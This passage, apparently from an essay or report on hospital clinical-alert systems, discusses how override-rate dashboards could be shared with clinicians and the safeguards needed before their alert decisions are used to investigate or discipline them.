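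Hospitals could report override rates by ward and role to the committee that manages alerts, and privately show each clinician their own rate beside those of colleagues with similar patients. The study of race and sex recommends dashboards of this kind, though it did not test whether they improve care. Even if comparisons are private, a clinician who rightly overrides more than colleagues may start to accept false alerts to match them. The dashboard would be safer if it also showed how many overrides and acceptances in reviewed samples from the ward were right.

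A hospital should look into a named clinician's decisions only when it has evidence beyond their override rate, such as harm to a patient or a reviewed sample with many clear errors. Even then, reviewers should speak to the clinician before reaching a conclusion, since the log may omit a phone call, a bedside examination or a senior colleague's instruction. Staff also need to know in advance who can see their records and whether managers can use them in disciplinary cases. If the hospital promises that the data are for safety and later uses them to punish someone, clinicians are likely to start responding to alerts in whichever way is easiest to defend.
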